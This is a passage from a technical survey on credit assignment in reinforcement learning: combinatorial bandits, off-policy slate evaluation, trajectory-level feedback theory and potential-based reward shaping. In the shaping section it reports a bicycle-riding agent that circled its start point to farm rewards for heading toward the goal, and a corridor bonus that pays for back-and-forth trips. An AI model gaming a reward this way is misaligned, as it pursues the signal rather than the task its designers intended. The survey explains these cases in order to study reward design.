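The factor $m$ is the product of two factors of $\sqrt m$. The page amounts to five separate bandit problems, each with $d/m = 20$ articles. A bandit with $K$ actions has a worst-case regret of order $\sigma\sqrt{Kn}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the learner's observations. If the learner observes each slot separately, the total regret over the five problems is of order $m\sqrt{dn/m} = \sqrt{mdn}$. If it observes only the total, its estimate for any one slot also includes the noise from the other four. When the slots' noise is independent, the standard deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$, and the regret rises to $m\sqrt{dn}$, the conjectured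 rate.

But visitors differ in ways that affect the entire page. For example, someone in a hurry clicks less on everything. In Cohen and colleagues' environment, all the losses in a round shift by the same random amount, so the variance of the total grows as $m^2$ instead of $m$, which adds the second $\sqrt m$. A learner that saw each slot's loss could cancel the shift by comparing slots within a single visit, but one that sees only the total can't distinguish the shift from a better or worse choice of articles. The shifts are independent from one round to the next, so this doesn't require an adversarial environment. The same rate applies to ranking and to finding the shortest path through a network from total travel times.

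A designer can cause part of this loss by adding up rewards that arrived separately. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation*, study recommendations that depend on the visitor. Their learner is given a set $\mathcal F$ of functions, one of which gives the true expected rewards. It fits the reward of each item and achieves a regret of order $\sqrt{mdn\log|\mathcal F|}$, which they prove optimal up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding guarantee for an older algorithm that adds up the item rewards first is worse by a factor of $\sqrt m$. In experiments on two web-search datasets, with slates (sets of items shown together) of three and two documents, the algorithm that learned from items earned the most of the online learners, and the one that learned from sums earned the least. The two algorithms also choose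 their slates differently, so summing the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

Feedback can also fall between individual rewards and their total. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration with Full-Bandit or Partial Linear Feedback* (2020) describes partial linear feedback, in which a learner sees certain sums of item rewards. If four items have rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the learner might see only the first reward, the sum of two of them, all four separately, or just the total of 1.5.

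Graph feedback, the subject of more recent work, extends the scale at the other end, from the parts toward full information. If a visitor clicks on one brand of tissues, a similar pack at the same price would probably have got a click too. Wen (2025), in *Adversarial Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Graph Feedback*, represents such links as a graph in which showing one item also reveals the rewards of its neighbors. The relevant quantity is the independence number $\alpha$, the size of the largest set of items of which none reveals another. If a page can show any $m$ of $d$ items, the regret is of order

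$$m\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{\alpha m n}$$

up to logarithmic factors. At $\alpha = d$ this is the semi-bandit rate, and at $\alpha = 1$ the rate for full information. If 100 items form 20 groups whose members reveal one another's rewards, the second term falls from 22,000 to 10,000 in the table's example.

The graph also changes how a learner should put pages together. Showing each item with the right probability is enough under semi-bandit feedback, but Wen proves that it isn't under graph feedback, and adds the condition that showing one item must never make another more likely to appear. In *Optimal Arm Elimination Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits*, Wen, Han and Zhou (2025) get the same worst-case rate with a different algorithm when rewards follow fixed distributions. If there is a clear gap between the items that belong on the page and the rest, the algorithm's regret grows only with the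 logarithm of $n$. They also show that the standard method, which picks the items with the highest plausible rewards, can do worse because it does too little deliberate exploration.

### Judging a new policy from old logs

Websites often want to know how a new policy would do before they show its pages to anyone. They have a log of $n$ visits, each with a visitor $x_i$, a slate $s_i$ that the old policy $\mu$ chose, and one reward $r_i$ for the complete slate. Estimating the value of a new policy $\pi$ from such a log is called off-policy evaluation. The textbook method, inverse propensity scoring, gives more weight to slates that the new policy would show more often:

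$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(s_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(s_i\mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

This estimate is unbiased as long as the old policy had some chance of showing every slate that the new one might choose. It makes no assumption about how the items affect each other, but its variance can be high. Suppose the old policy filled the five slots at random and the new policy picks one definite page for each visitor. A logged page then gets a weight of 3.2 million if it matches the new policy's choice and zero if it doesn't. In a log of a million visits, there is a 73% chance that no page matches, in which case the estimate is zero.

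Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation*, avoid this by assuming that the expected reward of a slate is a sum of unknown contributions, $\sum_j \phi_j(s_j)$, one from the item in each slot. Their pseudoinverse estimator reconstructs the value by linear regression. When the old policy fills the slots independently, it simplifies to

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{PI}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \left(\sum_{j=1}^m w_{ij} - m + 1\right) r_i, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\pi(s_{ij}\mid x_i)}{\mu(s_{ij}\mid x_i)}$$

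To see why this works, follow the contribution of slot 1. Multiplied by its own ratio, it averages to its value under the new policy. Multiplied by any of the other $m-1$ ratios, it averages to its value under the old policy, because those ratios average 1 and are independent of what is in slot 1. Subtracting $m-1$ removes exactly these copies. (This assumes that the new policy, too, fills its slots independently for a given visitor, as a policy with one definite page does.)

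In the example, a page that matches the new policy in $k$ slots gets the weight $20k - 4$, which ranges from −4 to 96, so every partial match adds information. The average squared weight is 96, compared with 3.2 million for whole-slate weighting. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a million logged visits, the standard error is at most 0.01. For whole-slate weighting, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 1.8, which is too large to be useful for rewards in that range.

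The pseudoinverse estimator is biased when items interact. For example, a page might have one slot for a flight and one for a hotel, with two options for each, and an old policy that chooses at random. The visitor books only if both are in Rome, which gives a reward of 1. A new policy that always shows the Rome flight and hotel has a value of 1. The estimator gives the matching pair a weight of 3, and the pair makes up a quarter of the log, so the estimate averages 0.75. If all five slots of the news page had to be right for any reward, the estimate would average 0.00003 instead of 1, however long the log was.

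Real interactions are rarely that extreme. Swaminathan and colleagues tested the estimator on search data with two measures of ranking quality. One adds up the relevance of the documents, weighted by position. The other isn't additive, because it gives a document less credit if an earlier one has probably satisfied the reader. The estimator was biased on the second measure, as expected, but it beat whole-slate weighting in all 40 conditions. It also had lower errors on 22,000 logged examples from a commercial search engine, with five results per page and two non-additive measures of user satisfaction. A model trained to predict a page's reward directly was often better when data were very scarce, but its bias limited it as the amount of data grew.

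Swaminathan and colleagues used the same regression to divide credit for 10 million page-level rewards among the slots on each page, then trained a ranking model on these estimated contributions. On the additive measure, the model's top three results scored 0.421, close to the 0.438 of a model trained on 800,000 separate relevance judgments and far above the 0.152 of random rankings. On the other measure, it scored 0.321, higher than the 0.311 of the model trained on relevance judgments. Totals can therefore replace item labels, though in this case that took more than ten times as many totals as labels, from pages filled at random.

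Interactions between slots remain a problem even when a reward is logged for every slot. One common estimator weights each slot's reward only by that slot's importance ratio. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020) points out that this estimator is biased if a reward also depends on other slots, and that more data concentrates its estimates around the wrong value.

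### Learning which slates to treat alike

The pseudoinverse estimator saves data by ignoring interactions. One can instead keep them and stop distinguishing slates that hardly differ in their effect. Kiyohara, Nomura and Saito (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Slate Bandit Policies via Optimizing Abstraction*, assign each slate to a group $z = \phi(s)$, called its abstraction, and weight by groups:

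$$\hat V_{\mathrm{LIPS}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(\phi(s_i)\mid x_i)}{\mu(\phi(s_i)\mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

If clicks on the news page depend only on the first two slots, grouping pages by the articles in those slots gives 400 groups and a maximum weight of 400. The estimate stays unbiased however strongly the two articles interact. Kiyohara and colleagues call such a grouping, or abstraction, sufficient if all slates in a group have the same expected reward. The method is the same as whole-slate weighting when every slate has its own group. Putting all slates in a single group makes every weight 1, so the estimate is the average reward of the old policy.

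An insufficient abstraction is biased only to the extent that slates in the same group differ both in expected reward and in how much more often the new policy shows them than the old one did. Accepting some bias can lower the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Kiyohara and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures. A sufficient abstraction with no bias and a variance of 1.0 has a mean squared error of 1.00, while a coarser one with a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.2 has an error of 0.45.

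They therefore train a neural network to form the groups. Its objective favors groups that contain enough information to reconstruct the slate and predict the reward, which keeps the bias low. A penalty with weight $\beta$ discourages the network from separating slates too sharply, which pushes the importance weights toward 1 and keeps the variance low. Increasing $\beta$ raises the bias and lowers the variance. An existing tuning method chooses $\beta$ from the logged data alone.

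The experiments used two collections of labeled documents, with documents as contexts and labels as items. Each slate had between 4 and 12 slots with ten options each, and the logs had between 1,000 and 16,000 entries. With 8 slots there are 100 million possible slates, which the network sorted into 100 groups. The learned abstraction had lower errors than whole-slate weighting, the pseudoinverse estimator and direct reward prediction in most settings. It also beat an estimator given the half of the slots that affected the reward. Grouping slates by those slots is a sufficient abstraction, but with 8 slots it leaves 10,000 combinations to tell apart, too many for a few thousand log entries.

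However, Kiyohara and colleagues simulated the rewards and chose three reward functions that all violate additivity, which puts the pseudoinverse estimator at a disadvantage. Their results leave open how the methods compare on live traffic, where effects may be close to additive.

### What bandits leave out

In all these problems, the page one visitor sees has no effect on the next visit, so an article's own click can serve as its credit when effects add up. In the two-step coding example, the quick patch earned one point immediately but ruled out three later points, and no way of dividing the immediate reward would have revealed that loss.

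Regret has a similar limit even when the environment reacts to the learner's actions. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that it compares the learner with a fixed action using the rewards that occurred, although always playing that action might have led to different rewards. A learner that chooses pages of sensational headlines can have low regret while driving readers away, because losing readers lowers the rewards of every possible page. The survey also mentions bandits in which choosing an action changes that action's state, but leaves them to other work.

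A language model's response fits the bandit setting if the whole response counts as one action, but not if each token does, because each token changes the text that the next one continues. Regret bounds for learners that see one total per trajectory have to account for those changes.

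## What one reward per trajectory costs in theory

A learner that sees only the total reward of each trajectory can work out how much each step is worth if the same steps recur in different combinations. Suppose a warehouse robot earns points for each visit to a shelf, and the number of points is fixed for each shelf. On one trip it visits shelf A twice and shelf B once and earns 5 points. On another it visits each shelf once and earns 3 points. A visit to shelf A must then be worth 2 points and a visit to shelf B 1 point.

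When rewards are noisy, least squares does the same job over many trips. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) count how often trajectory $i$ took each action in each state, $c_i(s,a)$, and look for the step rewards whose sums come closest to the observed totals $G_i$:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_i \Big(G_i - \sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\, r(s,a)\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert r\rVert^2$$

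The last term keeps the estimates moderate where there is little data. The fitted numbers are immediate rewards, and an action's immediate reward can have the opposite sign from the credit it deserves, as in the example of the quick patch and the rewrite. So the learner also estimates how each action changes the state and then computes the policy with the highest expected total reward over the trajectory, instead of using the fitted numbers as multipliers in an update.

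With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per trajectory and step rewards between 0 and 1, the best achievable regret over $K$ trajectories is of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$ for a learner that sees every reward. For a learner that sees only each trajectory's total reward, Efroni and colleagues prove an upper bound of order $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K$ when $SA \ge H$. This bound exceeds the optimum for the first learner by a factor of $S^{3/2}A\sqrt H$, which can be large but does not depend on $K$. The true gap may be smaller, because the second result is only an upper bound. The randomized exploration that keeps the computation tractable accounts for $\sqrt{SA}$ of this factor.

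REINFORCE also needs only each trajectory's total reward, and it doesn't need fitted rewards. But Efroni and colleagues point out that the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially in $H$ when exploration is hard. They conjecture that an exploration bonus would fix this.

### One bit instead of a total

Often the feedback is only a success-or-failure label, such as whether a robot folded the clothes properly. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) study this case in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*. Each trajectory has a hidden score $z$, and the learner sees a success with probability $\mu(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped curve that is steep around zero and flattens at both ends. Their algorithm's regret also grows as the square root of the number of episodes.

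With one reward per trajectory, the best policy may need to remember what happened earlier in the episode, even if the score is a sum over steps. Suppose the last step offers either one certain point or an even chance of zero or two. If the score so far is −3, the gamble gives a 16% chance of success and the certain point gives 12%. If the score so far is 1, the certain point is better, with 88% against 84%, so the right choice depends on the earlier steps as well as the current state.

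The regret bound also contains the square root of $\kappa$, the largest value of $1/\mu'(z)$, which grows roughly exponentially with the largest possible score. Where $\mu$ is nearly flat, $1/\mu'(z)$ is large and the verdict hardly depends on what the learner did. Shorter segments have smaller scores, so dividing an episode should help a great deal. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) proves that it does. Du and colleagues split each episode into $m$ equal segments, as a rater might judge a car's drive through an intersection separately from its parking. After each segment the learner sees a thumbs-up with probability $\mu(\text{sum of the segment's rewards})$. They look for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, whereas Chatterji and colleagues look for the one that gets the most thumbs-up.

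If each reward lies between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, the regret of their algorithm has an upper bound with the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

They also prove a lower bound that holds for any algorithm and nearly matches this exponential. In their simulations, with $H = 100$ and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, the factor is 72 billion for one segment, 12 for ten segments and 1.3 for a hundred. As the theory predicts, regret rose sharply when they reduced the number of segments from 20 to 1.

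To see where the exponential comes from, compare an attempt that earns 0.5 at each of 100 steps with one that earns 0.4:

| Segments | Sum per segment | Expected thumbs-down per attempt | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 or 40 | Practically 0 for both | 0 |
| 10 | 5 or 4 | 0.07 or 0.18 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 2 or 1.6 | 3.0 or 4.2 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.5 or 0.4 | 37.8 or 40.1 | 0.5 |

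With one verdict, both attempts get a thumbs-up every time, so the rater can't distinguish them. With 25 they are fairly easy to tell apart. With 100 it becomes slightly harder again, because each segment's sum differs by less while each thumb remains as random as before. The lower bound has a matching factor of $\sqrt m$, which takes over once the exponential is close to 1. (These two attempts differ equally at every step. If they differed in only one place, finer verdicts would also help to find it.)

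### Why finer sums help less

Du and colleagues get a very different result when the learner sees the sum of rewards for each segment instead of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. With known transitions, their algorithm's regret is of order $SA\sqrt{HK}$, and no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{SAHK}$. The number of segments, $m$, enters these bounds only inside a logarithm. In simulations with three states, five actions and 100 steps, regret stayed almost the same for small $m$ and fell slightly for large $m$.

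Regret depends on a policy's total reward. Suppose each step's reward has independent noise with variance 1. A single total over 100 steps then has noise variance 100. If the learner receives 100 separate rewards instead, each has noise variance 1, but the learner has to add them up to judge the policy, and the sum again has noise variance 100. Receiving only the total therefore loses no information for this purpose, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down discards nearly all of it when the total is large.

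The two bounds still differ by a factor of $\sqrt{SA}$, so finer feedback could still help, as it does on the news page from the bandit problem. If the page's five slots count as five steps, each with its own state and 20 possible articles, getting feedback on each slot separately lowers the regret by a factor of about $\sqrt5$, even when the slots' noise is independent. So the number of segments drops out only when the number of states and actions is fixed.

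*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) finds the same contrast between binary feedback and summed rewards when rewards depend linearly on known features of states and actions. It also considers segments of unequal length and finds that, under binary feedback, segments of equal length give the lowest regret bound, though this may be an artifact of the usual proof method.

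### Learning from a fixed dataset

All these learners choose their own trajectories. In offline learning, someone else has already collected the data with an old policy, and the learner has to find a better policy without trying anything out. Step rewards might seem more valuable here, since the new policy will combine steps in ways that the old totals never covered. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) challenge this view in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*

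Two measures describe how well the data cover a new policy $\pi$. Trajectory coverage, $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$, is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under $\pi$ and its probability under the old policy that generated the data. State-action coverage, $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$, is the largest such ratio for taking a given action in a given state at a given step. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 100 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. If the state is only the step number, $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is 2, while $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

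Offline methods with step rewards usually need only state-action coverage. Jia and colleagues prove that totals need no more. They fit step rewards $\hat r$ by least squares from a set $\mathcal R$ of candidates that includes the true ones, and scale total rewards to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated value of any policy $\pi$ is then off by at most a constant times

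$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories. Any offline method designed for step rewards can then use the fitted ones.

This is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards can cancel within a trajectory. If $\hat r$ is 0.2 too high in the first half and 0.2 too low in the second, the total is right. A new policy might combine the inflated first half with a different second half that doesn't cancel the error. The central lemma shows that this can't happen often. It relies on the Markov property, which means that what follows a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

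Suppose the old policy often visited a state by two routes, and the fitted rewards are 0.2 too high in total along one route and 0.2 too low along the other. The same continuations are possible after both routes, and one that cancels the first error would double the second. Some fitted totals would then be wrong on the data, which a good fit rules out. Every well-visited state must therefore have nearly the same accumulated error whichever route led there, and nearly the opposite error afterward. This prevents a large error from building up when a new policy moves between such states, even along routes that no one has tried. States without this property are rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ times as often. Squared errors in the total therefore grow by at most a factor of order $H^3C_{\mathrm{sa}}$, up to logarithms. For the 100-step example, that factor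 is 2 million, compared with $10^{30}$ for trajectory coverage.

Jia and colleagues conclude that, under standard coverage assumptions, learning from outcome rewards is statistically no harder than learning from process rewards, up to polynomial factors in the horizon $H$. They suspect that any gap seen in practice comes from the algorithms. The conclusion extends to preferences between two trajectories, but with a factor that grows exponentially with the range of total rewards, because the probability of a preference follows the same S-shaped curve as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

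A polynomial factor can still be large, and Ren and Xie (2026) determine it almost exactly in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* With step rewards between 0 and 1, so that totals go up to $H$, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $H^4C_{\mathrm{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. At the same reward scale, the bound from Jia and colleagues grows as $H^5$. The matching lower bound holds even with two actions, deterministic transitions and $C_{\mathrm{sa}} \le 2$, so the difficulty comes from compressing $H$ rewards into one number. According to Ren and Xie, learning from totals takes a factor of $H$ more trajectories than learning from step rewards.

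### Which step rewards are safe

If the learner can restart from intermediate states, it can also create step rewards by sampling continuations under some policy $\mu$. It might reward each action with its advantage $A^\mu(s,a)$ or with its Q-value, $Q^\mu(s,a)$, which is the expected return after the action without the value of the state subtracted. Jia and colleagues prove that advantages are safe for any $\mu$, however bad. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ under the true rewards, then its expected return with advantages as rewards is

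$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the same policy is best under both. This isn't guaranteed with Q-values, as a two-step example shows. From the start state, the agent moves to B or C and gets no immediate reward. It can then earn 1 or 0 in B, and 2/3 or 1/2 in C. The policy $\mu$ goes to B and would make the worse choice in either state.

| Path, with the better final choice | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
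|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through C | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Using Q-values favors C and loses a third of a point, because it counts the expected reward in C twice, once when the agent goes there and again when it collects the reward. Advantages count it only once because they subtract the value of C at the second step.

Jia and colleagues therefore call the common practice of using approximate Q-values as process rewards for language models theoretically incorrect. Their example proves that the practice can fail, but experiments with process reward models are needed to show how often it does. Using advantages instead is guaranteed to be safe only if they are exact. Estimation errors can lower the final policy's return by up to $2H\sqrt{C}$ times their root-mean-square size, where $C$ measures how well the states and actions used for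 the estimates cover all policies.

### When the learner has to explore

The offline results take coverage for granted. An online learner has to create its own, and fitting rewards first and planning afterward can then fail permanently. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. The first step always has the same reward, and the second offers two actions. Two reward models are possible:

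| | First step | Action 1 | Action 2 | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| False model | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Both models predict a total of 0.39 for action 2. A learner that fits the false model takes action 2, observes the 0.39 it predicted, and never tries action 1, so it loses 0.01 in every episode. Chen and colleagues avoid this by choosing rewards and values jointly, favoring combinations that predict a high return. Since the true model predicts 0.40 for action 1, their learner tries that action and learns that it is better. The number of episodes it needs is on the order of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ times a measure of how rich the candidate functions are. Coverability, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, is the state-action coverage of all policies under the best possible data distribution. This episode count is within about a factor of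 $H$ of the count for a comparable method that observes step rewards.

But Chen and colleagues also construct problems with only two steps and known transitions in which totals are exponentially worse. The agent first picks a vector $a$ from a large set of unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, one of which is the hidden target $v$. With $b = 2/3$, the expected rewards are

$$R_1 = \tfrac13\big[\max(0,\langle a,v\rangle - b) + \langle a,v\rangle + 1\big], \qquad R_2 = \tfrac13\big[1 - \langle a,v\rangle\big]$$

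where $\langle a,v\rangle$ measures how closely $a$ points toward the target. The second reward tells the learner how close it is, so it can home in on $v$ within about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. In the total, however, the informative parts cancel:

$$R_1 + R_2 = \tfrac23 + \tfrac13\max(0,\langle a,v\rangle - b)$$

The vectors in the set are far enough apart that every wrong choice has an expected total of exactly 2/3, and only $v$ gives 7/9. A learner that sees totals has to try the vectors one by one, and their number grows exponentially with $d$.

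### How the results fit together

The exponential example doesn't contradict the polynomial bounds, because its coverage is exponentially bad. Each vector leads to its own state, so even the best data distribution can give each of the $N$ vectors only a $1/N$ share, and $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ equals $N$. If a tenth of the trajectories in a dataset chose $v$, a learner could soon identify $v$ from their total rewards. In this problem, step rewards help by letting a learner find a good action that its data don't yet cover, so they lose that advantage when coverage is already good.

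The polynomial bounds also assume that the total is a sum of step rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action. Ren and Xie show that if a trajectory instead earns 1 when every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, an offline learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even with deterministic transitions and good state-action coverage. Suppose there are 20 steps, each with two actions, only one of them right, and the old policy chose between them at random. Then $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is only 2, but about one trajectory in a million succeeds, and the learner can't tell from the failures which steps were right.

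One can turn any such outcome into a sum by including the whole history in the state and giving the reward at the end, as is usual for language models. But then different histories never lead to the same state, so the argument about routes that meet no longer helps. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the level of tokens, state-action coverage essentially reduces to trajectory coverage. Their theorem is therefore much less informative about language models than about, for example, robots that can reach the same position in many ways.

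Trajectory coverage isn't always bad, though. If transitions are deterministic, a policy that reproduces only an old policy's successful attempts, in the same proportions, has a trajectory ratio of $1/p$, where $p$ is the old policy's success rate. For a model that solves a task in one of ten attempts, the ratio is 10, whether an attempt has 20 tokens or 20,000. For a model that succeeds once in a million attempts, the ratio is a million, and every attempt's total reward is zero until the first success.

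## Reward shaping: adding intermediate rewards

When almost every attempt fails, a designer can add rewards for signs of progress, so that the learner has something to learn from before its first success. This practice, known as reward shaping, makes the feedback finer, but it can also cause a policy the designer didn't want to earn the most reward.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, collecting rewards on each lap while it headed toward the goal.

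Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that lack a particular form. Their method gives every state a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising the state is, and adds the change in potential to each reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The bicycle then loses potential whenever it rides away from the goal. Without discounting, a lap that ends where it began earns exactly nothing.

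### Why the best policy stays the same

Over a complete trajectory, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, at the same discount. These terms cancel (the sum telescopes), which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T+1}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Here $s_{T+1}$ is the terminal state, in which the episode ends. If $\Phi$ is zero in every terminal state, the shaped return is $G_0 - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent has no influence on where it starts, so all policies lose the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. (In a task that never ends, the leftover term vanishes as long as $\gamma < 1$ and the potentials are bounded.)

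Starting the same sum from a later state $s$ shows that shaping lowers both the value of $s$ and the expected return after each action there by $\Phi(s)$, so their difference, the advantage, does not change. This holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

The terminal condition, that the potential be zero when an episode ends, matters whenever an episode can end in more than one way. Suppose one exit gives a reward of 5 and another gives 3, without discounting. If the designer leaves a potential of 4 at the second exit and 0 at the first, the second is worth 7 and the agent takes it. The condition can look odd in practice, because a coding agent whose potential is the number of passing tests gains a point for each new test that passes and then loses all the points when it submits. The shaping rewards therefore change only the timing of the feedback, and the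 final check still determines the agent's goal.

Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the task, any other form of added reward can make a suboptimal policy look best. This explains why Jia and colleagues found that advantages are safe as step rewards but Q-values are not. Rewarding each action with its advantage under some policy $\mu$ amounts to shaping with $\Phi = V^\mu$, whereas Q-values don't have the potential form.

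### A corridor with four cells

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates the problem with a corridor. The agent starts in cell 1, and the goal is to the right of cell 4. Each step earns a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which earns 100, and rewards are not discounted. The table compares a plain bonus for moving right with two potentials. The first potential is −9, −6, −3 and 0 in cells 1 to 4, and the second is each cell's optimal value (97, 98, 99 and 100). Both are zero at the goal.

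| | Original reward | Bonus of 3 for moving right | Potential rising by 3 per cell | Optimal value as potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step right from cell 1, 2 or 3 | −1 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Step left from cell 2, 3 or 4 | −1 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| Step from cell 4 into the goal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| One step right and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Direct route from cell 1 to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 | 0 |

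With the plain bonus, a step right and back gains a point, so the agent can always increase its total reward by making one more round trip before reaching the goal. Either potential keeps the loss of 2 points per round trip that the original reward gave.

The shaping in the last column turns a long task into a one-step task. In the original corridor, an agent in cell 1 gets −1 for stepping right and can't yet tell that the move was good. It has to reach the goal and then work out how much each earlier step contributed. With the optimal value as the potential, every step right earns 0 and every step left earns −2, so the agent only has to compare immediate rewards. These shaped rewards are the actions' advantages under the optimal policy, which are zero for the best actions and negative for all others. PPO's one-step surprise is also a shaped reward, with the critic's prediction as the potential.

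Anyone who knows the optimal values has already solved the task, so Ng and colleagues used rough estimates. In a grid where a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction, they set each cell's potential to minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a cell eight steps away has a potential of −10. For a task with numbered flags to collect in order, they based the estimate on how many flags were left.

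### An initial guess in another form

Q-learning keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the best return achievable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After every step, it moves the estimate toward $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with each estimate $Q(s,a)$ higher by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experiences, both make the same updates.

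The proof is by induction. Suppose both tables have changed by the same amounts so far. The potentials in the second learner's table add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to the error in its next update through the target and subtract $\Phi(s)$ through the old estimate. Together these terms equal the shaping reward $F$ that the first learner receives, so both tables again change by the same amount. The tables therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for all actions in a state. Nearly all common ways of choosing actions depend only on differences between the actions' estimates, so the two learners also behave alike.

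For such a learner, the potential is a first guess at the values, which experience corrects. But the guess affects where the learner explores first. If the corridor's potential rose to the left, a Q-learner would start by exploring the dead end. The optimal policy would still be to go right, but the learner might run out of training time before finding it. Wiewiora warns that initial values below the true ones can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the task, whereas optimistic values keep it polynomial if the environment is deterministic.

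Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the optimal values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid and found that learning speed still depended on the initial values in the agent's table. With this potential, the best actions have a shaped value of zero. If the table starts at zero, untried actions look as good as the best one, so the agent has to try them all. If it starts slightly lower, the first good action the agent tries looks better than the untried ones. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites earlier work with a similar finding for agents that explore by occasionally acting at random.

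With several agents, the guess can affect the final result as well as the speed of learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, meaning the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria, some better for everyone than others, and they show in experiments that shaping can change which one the agents settle on.

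Potential-based shaping may speed up learning only slightly in large tasks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with it than with ordinary shaping, but that the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them.

### Shortening the horizon as well

A perfect potential makes the corridor a one-step task, but an ordinary learner doesn't know that. It still tries to estimate returns all the way to the goal. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore reduce the discount factor too. They start with a heuristic $h(s)$, a guess at the optimal value of each state, and train the agent on a modified task:

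$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

The effect is easiest to see in the target that the agent learns from, which becomes

$$r + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,h(s') + \lambda\,V(s')\big]$$

$\lambda$ sets how much of the future comes from the agent's own value estimates, and the heuristic supplies the rest. PPO's $\lambda$ has a similar role, but here $\lambda$ changes the task itself. At $\lambda = 1$ the task is the original one. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent looks one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that, which makes the task a bandit problem with the state as context. The modified task is equivalent to potential-based shaping with $h$ and a discount of $\lambda\gamma$.

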